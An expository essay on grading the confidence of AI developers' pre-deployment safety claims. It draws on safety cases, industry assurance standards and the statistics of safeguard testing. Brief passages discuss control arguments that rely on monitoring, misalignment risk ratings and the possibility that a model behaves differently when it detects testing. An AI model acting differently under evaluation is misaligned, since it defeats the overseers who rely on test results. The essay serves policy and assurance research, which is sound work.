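# Graded confidence, documentation and penalties for AI safety claims made before deployment

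## What a safety claim is and what it means to grade it

A safety claim is a developer's written conclusion about how dangerous an AI model is, or how well its safeguards work, under stated conditions. Companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, test them before release and publish such claims. Developers cite the claims to justify a release, and governments, insurers and customers rely on them because few outsiders can run the same tests. Yet two identically worded claims may rest on very different evidence, one on an afternoon of probing and the other on months of testing that an independent team has repeated. Under a proposed remedy called grading, the developer labels each claim with a confidence grade that shows how strongly the evidence supports it. What the developer must document, who checks the work and what penalty follows an unfounded claim can then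 depend on the grade.

### What developers assert, and to whom

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates the claims developers make. Anthropic treats the model as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) but not novel ones (CB-2). Its internal measures show no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of its own development work. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards).

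OpenAI assigns its models to risk tiers according to how dangerous their capabilities are. It placed both versions of GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The larger version, Astra, also reached High for AI self-improvement.

Some of these statements are measurements and others are judgments. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call the first kind descriptive and the second normative. A refusal rate of 94% on a set of harmful prompts is descriptive on its own, but a developer who uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release is making a normative claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that normative claims have the highest stakes and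 are the ones outsiders can least often reproduce.

The first audience for a safety claim is inside the company that makes it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that may review the company's determinations and a board committee that oversees them. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, examine some models. Anthropic has committed to giving external reviewers private versions of its risk reports, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note, and to publishing versions with as few redactions as it can. Customers, insurers and most officials see only what is public.

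### Evaluations, model reports and safety cases

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can get it to do. Developers gather the results in a model report, a document on the model's risks and safeguards that they file or publish at release. Public model reports are commonly called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on training data, internal use of the model, capabilities in each risk category, threat modelling and safeguards.

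A model report can list findings without ever explaining why they add up to an acceptable release. A safety case has to give that explanation: it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older industries, and the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

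- the scope, meaning the system and the conditions for which the argument holds;
- the objectives the system has to meet;
- the arguments that it meets them;
- the evidence for those arguments.

In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reader otherwise. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to state how confident it is in each claim in the argument, which is a rudimentary form of grading.

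Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments by what they assume about the model. An inability argument holds that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument allows that it might, and holds that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause harm but will reliably behave as intended. (They add deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for other AI systems, for a time when the systems have outgrown human judgment.)

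Developers cannot choose freely among these arguments. AISI could say that capability evaluations were enough to address certain severe risks from 2024 models, because those models lacked the necessary abilities. A developer that has rated its own model Critical for cybersecurity can no longer argue inability in that field, so its case depends mostly on how well its safeguards hold.

### A probability inside the claim and a probability about it

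The top line of a safety case is usually a yes-or-no statement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They point out that a developer can rarely say this without reservation, which leaves the reader unsure how much confidence the statement deserves. Developers sometimes abandon the yes-or-no form. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the summary of Google's safety assessment for that model uses the words "cannot rule out" about various thresholds.

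One way to make a safety claim more precise is to put a number in it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent, in which the top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. This is far more informative than "safe", but a reader may still ask how sure anyone can be of the 1 in 10,000.

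Barrett and colleagues answer by keeping two probabilities apart, and they explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster announces that tomorrow will be sunny. Past records show that such forecasts fail 1 time in 20, and there is reason to expect the same in future, so the forecaster can add that she is 95% confident. The 95% describes her method and its record. It is a separate quantity from the forecast, and would remain one if the forecast were itself a probability, say an 80% chance of sun. In their notation,

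$$P_{dss} = f(P_c, P_{conf})$$

where $P_{dss}$ is the belief that the deployed system will be safe, $P_c$ is the probability of safety that the claim asserts, and $P_{conf}$ is the confidence in the argument behind the claim. They do not specify the function $f$.

The two quantities can trade off, so a developer has a choice. It can claim that the system poses no cyber risk, which sets $P_c$ at 1, but the argument for such a strong claim will deserve less confidence. Or it can claim only that the probability of damage above a given number of billions of dollars is at most a given percentage, and defend that weaker claim with more confidence. Either choice can be honest. But a reader who sees the claim without the confidence will tend to prefer the developer with the bolder claim, which gives developers a bad incentive to claim more.

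Many specialists doubt that confidence can be reliably quantified. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 held negative views of quantitative methods and one held a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues apply, say its absolute values mean little and should be used only for comparison, for example between two versions of an argument. In the trial on a cyber safety case, even a fragment with seven components required about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

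These objections seem strongest when the number summarizes expert opinion about a whole safety case. They are weaker against a narrow claim about a failure rate in a defined test, where much of the confidence comes from counting trials, and this is a reason to grade narrow claims first.

### Four scales that a single label can blur

Confidence is one of four scales that people routinely confuse when they talk about AI safety. The others are the severity of the risk, the strength of the claim and the depth of outside checking.

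Risk tiers grade severity, or how bad the harm could be. Even on this scale, the companies' labels are not equivalent. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the wording and found that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High tier without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

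A claim's strength is how much it asserts. A claim is stronger if it states a lower failure rate or covers a wider range of conditions or a longer period. "We found no critical jailbreak" is much weaker than "there is no critical jailbreak". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes an absolute claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a given purpose, from a marginal one, that it is at least as safe as the version before it. The marginal claim is often easier to support, but it is worth little if the earlier version was unsafe.

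Confidence, the third scale, measures how well the evidence supports the claim exactly as worded. Depth of outside checking measures how much an independent party could see and verify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for this, running from a time-limited audit to continuous verification. The level expresses the auditor's confidence in its findings, not its judgment of the company, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

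Published safety documents can blur the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and explained that the change reflected its increased uncertainty after recent incidents. This is defensible, since someone who has become less sure that a risk is tiny may reasonably give it a higher estimate. Still, a reader who saw only the new label could not tell whether the model had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less certain. Separate labels for risk and confidence would have shown which had changed.

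A dispute over Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, was also about confidence. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed one of the company's thresholds on automated AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could not say so with confidence, because METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. METR's estimate referred to a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in capability, so it gave an outsider grounds to contest Anthropic's confidence but did not settle whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

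### An invented example with three grades

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a new model: "under the stated test conditions, the safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests". The developer, the claim and the grades in this example are invented.

| Grade (invented) | Bound on the failure rate | Confidence in the bound | Test conditions shown to match real use | Result reproduced by an outsider |
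|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None claimed | None stated | Not required | Not required |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Not required | Not required |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Required | Required |

At Grade 1 the developer vouches only for having tested the safeguards, so the 1 in 1,000 figure is at most a target. At Grade 2 it vouches for the figure itself. For a given test result, the stronger the bound, the lower the confidence in it. If the developer draws about 3,000 prohibited requests at random and independently, and the safeguards stop every one, the result supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a weaker bound of 1 in 500 at more than 99%, and a stronger bound of 1 in 2,000 at only about 78%.

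The percentage covers only one source of error, chance variation in which requests were sampled. Real attackers may write requests very different from those in the test set, or the developer may have scored the answers too leniently. A larger sample would not fix either problem, but the two extra conditions at Grade 3 address both. Grade 3 combines confidence with outside checking, on the view that independent reproduction is itself evidence for the claim. A scheme could just as well report the two separately.

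The grade does not account for the severity of failures. A system with a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would let through nearly 1,000 of every million prohibited requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on what is being requested, which could be anything from insults to nerve agents.

### What a regulator, a buyer and a court would gain

A regulator could use grades to demand stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for more extreme outcomes, and cite civil aviation, which uses a matrix of five likelihood levels and five severity levels. In the invented example, a regulator might require Grade 3 for a model in the Critical tier but accept Grade 1 for a much weaker model. Without grades, the regulator receives the same claim of "adequately safeguarded" from every developer, often based on proprietary internal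 tests which, as Anterola and colleagues observe, are difficult for third parties to verify.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar system for scientific publication, in which a claim gets full weight if its evidence is public and strong but qualified weight if reviewers can examine the evidence only in confidence. If no outsider can examine the evidence, the claim may appear as context but may not support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold.

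Grades help buyers compare models. A hospital choosing between two models may find the same sentence about safeguards in both system cards. If one developer claims Grade 1 and the other Grade 3, the hospital knows which model it needs to add filters to, and an insurer knows which one to charge more for. Brundage and colleagues say that users, investors, insurers and policymakers need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist.

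A graded claim lets a court check from records whether the developer ran the tests that its grade implies, on as many requests and under the conditions it stated. Whether the model was safe is harder to settle after a harmful failure, because experts can dispute it endlessly and a single failure does not disprove a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An overstated grade would then be a fault in itself, whatever the model went on to do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests a stricter version of this check, in which each piece of evidence has a computable ceiling and any safety case that asserts more confidence than the ceilings allow counts as unsound. How to combine the ceilings of different kinds of evidence remains an open problem, and the paper expresses doubt that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative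 argument.

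## How other fields grade claims and evidence

Engineers, auditors, doctors and climate scientists have for decades graded claims that, like AI safety arguments, combine numbers with judgment. They usually use a short scale of named levels. The scales look alike but measure different things, such as how often a device may fail, how thoroughly someone checked it, or how far to trust a body of research. Anyone who borrows a scale for AI has to know which of these it measures.

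### A failure rate for each safety function

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that people's safety depends on, such as the controls of a chemical plant. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) describes how engineers apply it. They identify each event that could injure someone, estimate its risk and compare that with the risk society will tolerate. If the risk is too high, they can add a safety function, such as a valve that shuts when pressure rises too far. The more risk the function has to remove, the higher its safety integrity level (SIL), which ranges from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4.

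Each level is a band of failure rates. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows fewer than 1 per 100 million hours. Functions that rarely have to act are graded on a separate scale by failures per use, with fewer than 1 in 10 allowed at SIL 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Ladkin's example is the lever on British trains that applies the brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. Across the whole system it has to act less than once a year, so at SIL 4 it might fail once in 10,000 years. He thinks that is needlessly strict and that SIL 2 or SIL 3 would be enough.

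ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, lists two conditions for reaching the level in addition to a low failure rate. The hardware must tolerate faults to a set degree, and the engineers must have used suitable methods to design and build the function.

The per-use scale would make an AI safeguard look better than it is. The previous section's invented claim, that a model's safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests, would meet the numerical limit for SIL 3 on that scale. But a popular model may receive prohibited requests all day. If it received 1,000 an hour, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean nearly one failure every hour, about 100,000 times the limit for SIL 1 in continuous use.

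Grades for the parts of a system also do not carry over to the whole. Ladkin credits the engineer Derek Fowler with an example from air traffic control, which may have 100 independent subsystems. Even if each fails only once in a billion hours, the lowest rate in the SIL 4 range, their combined failure rate is about once in 10 million hours, which is only SIL 2.

### Levels that prescribe the work

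Aviation regulators use DO-178C to judge aircraft software. Its design assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). A safety assessment of the aircraft determines the level. Assessors consider what happens if a function stops and what happens if it does the wrong thing. The second is often worse, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

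The level then determines how much work the developer must do. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. Level E has none. One objective is to show that the detailed requirements trace back to the requirements for the whole system. Higher levels also demand more independence between the people who write the software and the people who verify it. *AC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises applicants to satisfy every objective for their level and produce the records that demonstrate it.

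*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes an explicit warning in DO-178C that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Level A means that a failure would be catastrophic and that the developer worked with matching thoroughness. In the terms of the previous section, the label combines the severity of the risk with the thoroughness of the work, and leaves out how often the software will fail.

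The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products, divide the work similarly. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) observes that in both schemes the vendor produces evidence and an evaluator checks it. The seven evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1, where the evaluator tests the product's functions, to EAL7, where the developer must also verify the design with formal mathematics. The vendor writes the security claims that the evaluator checks, so a product can earn a high level for a very narrow claim. A buyer who compares two products by their levels alone may choose the one that protects against less.

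### Two kinds of audit conclusion

Auditors grade their conclusions by how much evidence they have gathered. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's emissions report, has two levels of assurance. For one of them, reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for instance that in the auditor's opinion the company has complied with the stated criteria in all material respects.

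For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The auditor concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. Much of what developers publish about AI models has the same negative form, such as a statement that they found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The value of such a statement depends on how hard the developer looked.

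ISAE 3000 attaches no percentage to either reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors rely on professional judgment, and the levels have meaning because other auditors can examine the working papers and decide whether the work was sufficient. Early drafts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the auditing term "reasonable assurance", but AI safety has no comparable profession to review the work.

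### Grading evidence and judgment

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence for one outcome at a time, such as whether a drug reduces heart attacks. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

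- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies;
- inconsistency between the results of different studies;
- indirectness, where the patients or treatments differ from the ones in question;
- imprecision, usually because there is too little data;
- publication bias, where unfavourable results have probably stayed in a drawer.

Raters can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely sources of error would have hidden the effect.

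Several of these reasons apply to AI evaluations. Results from test requests that differ from what real attackers write are indirect evidence. A developer that runs ten evaluations and publishes the best four creates publication bias. Unlike a bare percentage, a GRADE rating comes with its reasons, so a reader can see what kind of new evidence would improve it.

GRADE also separates certainty about an effect from the strength of the resulting recommendation. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient would otherwise probably die. A regulator could likewise have good reason to delay a model's deployment on low-certainty evidence of a very severe risk, and could say openly that the certainty is low.

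The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes likelihood from confidence, as Barrett and colleagues do with their weather forecaster. It rates confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. When it can estimate the probability of an outcome, it uses a second set of terms, each defined by a probability range, so it can report high confidence that something is unlikely.

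US intelligence analysts work under a directive, ICD 203, that also separates confidence from likelihood. They may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The directive and the IPCC define likelihood words differently. "Likely" means 55% to 80% under ICD 203 and at least 66% to the IPCC, which would call a 60% chance "about as likely as not". Anyone using a grade outside its own field therefore has to include its definitions.

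### Who assigns the grade, and what an error costs

| Scheme | What the grade measures | Who assigns it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (IEC 61508) | Reliability that a safety function needs | Engineers, from a hazard analysis | The regulator may take the company to court, as in the UK |
| Design assurance level (DO-178C) | Severity of a software failure, and the work that follows from it | Safety assessors, under the regulator's oversight | The regulator can withhold approval |
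| Evaluation assurance level (Common Criteria) | Depth of a security evaluation | The vendor proposes it, a laboratory checks and a national body certifies | The national body can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Limited or reasonable assurance (ISAE 3000) | Evidence behind an auditor's conclusion | The auditor | Professional discipline or a lawsuit |
| GRADE | Certainty of a body of evidence | Review authors or a guideline panel | A later review corrects it |
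| IPCC language | Confidence in a finding and, separately, likelihood | Author teams | A later assessment corrects it |
| ICD 203 language | Confidence in a judgment and, separately, likelihood | Intelligence analysts | Internal review, with no fixed penalty |

Sanctions in these fields mostly punish bad work. Climate scientists, for example, are not fined when an outcome they rated unlikely occurs. Ladkin reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive often uses IEC 61508 to test whether a company reduced its risks as far as was reasonably practicable. A company that cannot document that it followed the steps in the standard may fail that test even if its equipment never failed.

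### Whether more work means fewer failures

Schemes that punish bad work assume that good work makes a system safer. Ladkin's main objection to IEC 61508 is that nobody had shown this with the precision its safety integrity levels (SILs) imply. The standard recommends development techniques for each SIL, but no study had linked a particular technique to a particular level of quality.

He compares the levels with measured software quality. Typical safety-critical code contained about 1 error per 1,000 lines, and the best developers had reached about 1 per 25,000. Engineers can rarely predict what an error will do, so they should cautiously assume that any error could cause a dangerous failure. SIL 3 allows fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The measurements do not show that the recommended techniques make software good enough to meet that limit. Ladkin reports that many engineers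 think the SIL requirements cannot be fixed.

Testing cannot easily close this gap either. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from an annex to IEC 61508 that shows how long existing software must run without failure to qualify. At 95% confidence, SIL 4 requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single device, and SIL 1 requires 3 million hours. The previous section used the same arithmetic to get a bound of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 blocked requests. By 1993, two research teams had concluded that statistical testing could not feasibly establish software failure rates below about 1 in 100,000 hours.

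Daniels and Tudor also doubt the table's assumption about what long failure-free running shows. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Running it for longer on other dates would not have exposed the error.

DO-178C does not promise a failure rate, so it can't be criticized for promising an unproven one, but it is unclear what the extra objectives at Level A achieve. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), which covers the previous version, found no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A or of any difference between the five levels. One analysis it cites found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code.

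Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA. The committee that wrote DO-178C had agreed that nearly all its objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why, and least of all on why an objective belonged to one level and not another.

Daniels and Tudor defend the document by citing aviation's safety record. They count more than 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with the document's two versions. In that time, they report, investigators have not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software that failed to meet its requirements. They conclude that satisfying the document's objectives has been sufficient.

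Rushby and colleagues offer a theory of how such a record could support the levels. In their account, more assurance work makes regulators more confident that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. The probability that it survives $n$ flights without failure is then

$$P(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})(1 - p_F)^n$$

where $p_{nf}$ is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and $p_F$ is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The first term does not shrink however many flights there are. To take invented numbers, suppose that regulators are 90% sure the software is fault-free, and that faulty software would fail on 1 flight in 10,000. The chance of no failure is then about 99% over the first 1,000 flights, and it never falls below 90%.

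An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 before certification. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators initially need enough confidence only for the first six months, when the fleet is small, rather than for the whole lifetime. Six months without a failure then justify confidence in the next six with a larger fleet, and the process repeats. The theory explains why a process grade and a service record justify more confidence in combination than they do separately. In 2014 it was still a proposal, and Rushby and colleagues did not yet know what values of $p_{nf}$ the levels deserve. They suggested, among other things, asking certifiers for estimates.

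The record is strong evidence that aviation's system for software works as a whole, but much weaker evidence for the individual levels, because it cannot show that Level A software fails less often than Level B software would have in its place. People also contributed to the record. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that pitched unexpectedly after a unit supplying its flight data failed, and landed safely because the pilot disengaged the autopilot. He quotes Rushby's suggestion that safety culture, experience and conservatism may also explain part of the success.

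The record is also limited to failures to meet requirements. Daniels and Tudor recount that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified, and those requirements caused it to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. Holloway and Graydon found that the argument behind DO-178C depends on sound system requirements and a separate safety assessment. An AI safeguard could fail in the same way if it blocked everything on a list of prohibited topics but the list omitted a dangerous one.

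### Choices left to anyone grading AI claims

Grades can be numbers or words. Numbers are easier to check, but they can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A numerical scale also needs a range that fits the field. Ladkin cites Martyn Thomas's complaint that a function which may fail once in 10,000 hours can be critical and hard to build, yet falls below SIL 1 and so receives no guidance. AI developers have no service record comparable to those in aviation or chemical plants, and a scale copied from those fields might leave all their claims below its lowest level. It is probably better to use numbers for narrow test results and defined words for the overall judgment, and to state, as DO-178C does, when a grade implies no failure rate.

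A grade can reward either process or outcome. An outsider can check a process before release, while a rare failure may take years to appear. But the process can turn into paperwork. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which applies DO-178C's rules of evidence to AI governance documents, stresses that a record is adequate evidence only if it supports the specific claim, survives review by someone other than its producer and agrees with the related records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recommend aviation's documentation and outside validation as a model for AI, and argue that these practices helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. The case for copying aviation's documentation seems much stronger than the case for copying its levels, whose separate effects nobody has measured.

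A process grade also needs a rule for how much work each model requires. Aircraft engineers can derive the amount from what the software does on a particular aircraft, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, describes setting requirements either by the risk of the application or by the capability of the model. Many applications are still unknown before release, so capability is often the only one a developer can assess then.

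A grading scheme must also settle who assigns the grade. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries. In aviation, manufacturers produce the evidence, accredited evaluators check it, and the authorities oversee the evaluators. In medicine, no regulator oversees GRADE ratings, but the reviewers are still mostly judging studies that other people ran. A developer that grades its own evaluations designed the tests, scored the answers and wants to release the model, so its grade is less independent than one from a routine review of a heart drug.

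## How test results become a stated level of confidence

When a claim is about the failure rate in a defined test, a developer can calculate its confidence from the number of tests and the number of failures. A claim that a whole system is safe also needs an argument, and specialists disagree about whether anyone can usefully quantify confidence in that argument.

### What a clean run of tests supports

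Take the invented developer again, which claims that its safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests. If the true failure rate is $p$, the safeguards stop a single test request with probability $1-p$, and they stop $n$ independent requests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. At any higher failure rate a clean run is less likely still. A tester who sees $n$ clean results can therefore conclude that either the rate is below $p$ or something has happened whose probability was at most $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the confidence in "the failure rate is below $p$" is

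$$C = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean tests that a developer needs for a chosen confidence:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 tests with no failures, and 99% confidence requires 4,603. At 95%, dividing 3 by the number of failure-free tests gives nearly the same upper bound on the failure rate without logarithms.

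In the invented scheme, 3,000 clean tests would earn Grade 2 but not Grade 3, which requires 99% confidence. At 99%, the same tests support a bound of only about 1 in 650. Another 1,603 clean tests would meet the confidence requirement, though Grade 3 has two further conditions.

Now suppose that two of the 3,000 requests get through. The observed failure rate is 1 in 1,500, which is still better than the claim. But safeguards with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would do at least this well about 42% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is lower. To find the upper bound, the tester looks for the rate at which two or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

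$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{3000}{k}p^k(1-p)^{3000-k}=0.05$$

The solution is about 0.21%, or 1 in 480, so the developer loses Grade 2. With two failures, the developer would need about 6,300 tests in total to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 again.

A rule that allows no failures can also fail good systems. Safeguards with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, would still let at least one of 3,000 requests through about 26% of the time. A sensible developer would therefore plan a larger test that allows a few failures, and would have to set the plan in advance. If the developer instead repeats the 3,000-request test with new requests until one run has no failures, safeguards with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 have a better than 1 in 5 chance of passing within five runs.

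### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formula assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 300 ideas, each worded ten ways, and the safeguards treat all ten versions alike. The developer then has 300 independent tests, which support a bound of only about 1 in 100. Requests the developer used to tune the safeguards are not independent evidence either, because the developer has already fixed the failures they revealed.

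The test requests must also be representative of those the model will receive. If a tenth of real prohibited requests belong to a type missing from the test set, and the safeguards fail on half of those, the real failure rate is at least 5%.

Finally, testers need to try as hard as real attackers would, which evaluators call full elicitation. Attackers can retry, so even a low failure rate per request can give a determined attacker a high chance of success. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Testers also have to recognise failures. If their scoring misses one harmful answer in five, 3,000 tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 800, rather than 1 in 1,000.

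The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If a model can tell a test from real use, its test results could fail to predict its behavior in real use at all.

### Confidence in a rate and the chance of the next failure

A claim of "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000" leaves a 5% chance that the rate is at least 1 in 1,000, so a buyer cannot conclude from it that the next prohibited request has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011) works out the worst case for someone who knows only the stated confidence. Its approach is Bayesian, meaning that it treats probability as a degree of belief, and conservative, meaning that it assumes the worst wherever that belief is unspecified.

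Let $x$ be the doubt, here 0.05. With probability $1-x$ the claim is true, and in the worst case the failure rate is then only just below $p$. With probability $x$ the claim is false, and in the worst case the safeguards then fail every time. The chance that the next request gets through can therefore be as high as

$$(1-x)p + x = x + p - xp$$

If a developer has 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the worst-case probability of failure is about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong, since the worst case assumes the system would then always fail. Tightening the claim to 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would reduce the worst case only to 5.0%. To bring it down to 1 in 1,000, the developer would need something like 99.95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 2,000.

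The worst case is too pessimistic, because safeguards that fail every time would not have passed 3,000 relevant tests. Bloomfield (2024) uses a version of the formula that replaces total failure with a ceiling, the highest failure rate that is plausible if the claim is wrong. If the buyer has good reason to think that this rate could not exceed 10%, the 5.1% falls to about 0.6%. Evidence that a safeguard would still work most of the time if the claim were wrong can therefore be more useful to the buyer than a tighter bound in the claim itself.

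A reader who assumes more gets a much lower figure. If they considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before testing, then after 3,000 clean tests the chance that the next request gets through is only 1 in 3,002. The same tests can therefore support any figure from about 0.03% to 5.1%, depending on what the reader assumes about the cases in which the claim is false.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

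With the same starting assumption, 3,000 clean tests give only about an even chance that the next 3,000 requests will also be clean, and about a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993) that, without other information, a period of failure-free operation justifies little more than an even bet on another period of the same length. Demonstrating very low failure rates therefore requires impractically long tests, such as the 340,000 years for SIL 4 in the previous section.

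Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and then examined ways around it. One was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that if one version made an error, the others could catch it. The combined failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli found no way to show that they do without the impossible amount of testing that the method was meant to avoid.

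AI developers that stack safeguards can overstate their confidence if they assume the safeguards fail independently. Two filters that each miss 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests would together miss 1 in a million if their failures were independent, but a request in an obscure language or a disguised format might get past both. To show a rate of 1 in a million directly at 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 3 million prohibited requests without one getting past both filters.

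That number is less unrealistic for AI than for aircraft, since a computer can send millions of requests and no test flights are needed. Producing that many realistic attacks and scoring them carefully would be harder. For catastrophic events, however, direct testing is infeasible, because showing that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million a year would require about 30 million system-years without such an event.

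Aircraft regulators combine failure-free operation with prior confidence in the software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that someone who is already 95% sure a system has no critical faults can expect, after $n$ hours without failure, another $10n$ hours without failure. Someone with no prior confidence would have only an even chance of another $n$. They say this prior confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Developers of large neural networks do not have that understanding. Failure-free tests can still raise their confidence, but they start with less of it than the makers of flight software.

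### Assurance 2.0: a sound argument before a number

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, to make the rest of the reasoning explicit. It has four parts: a check that the argument is logically sound, an estimate of its probability, a search for defeaters (specific doubts that would undermine a step), and a judgment on the doubts that remain. They developed it for conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants, and Barrett and colleagues then tried it on a published template for an inability argument about cyber misuse.

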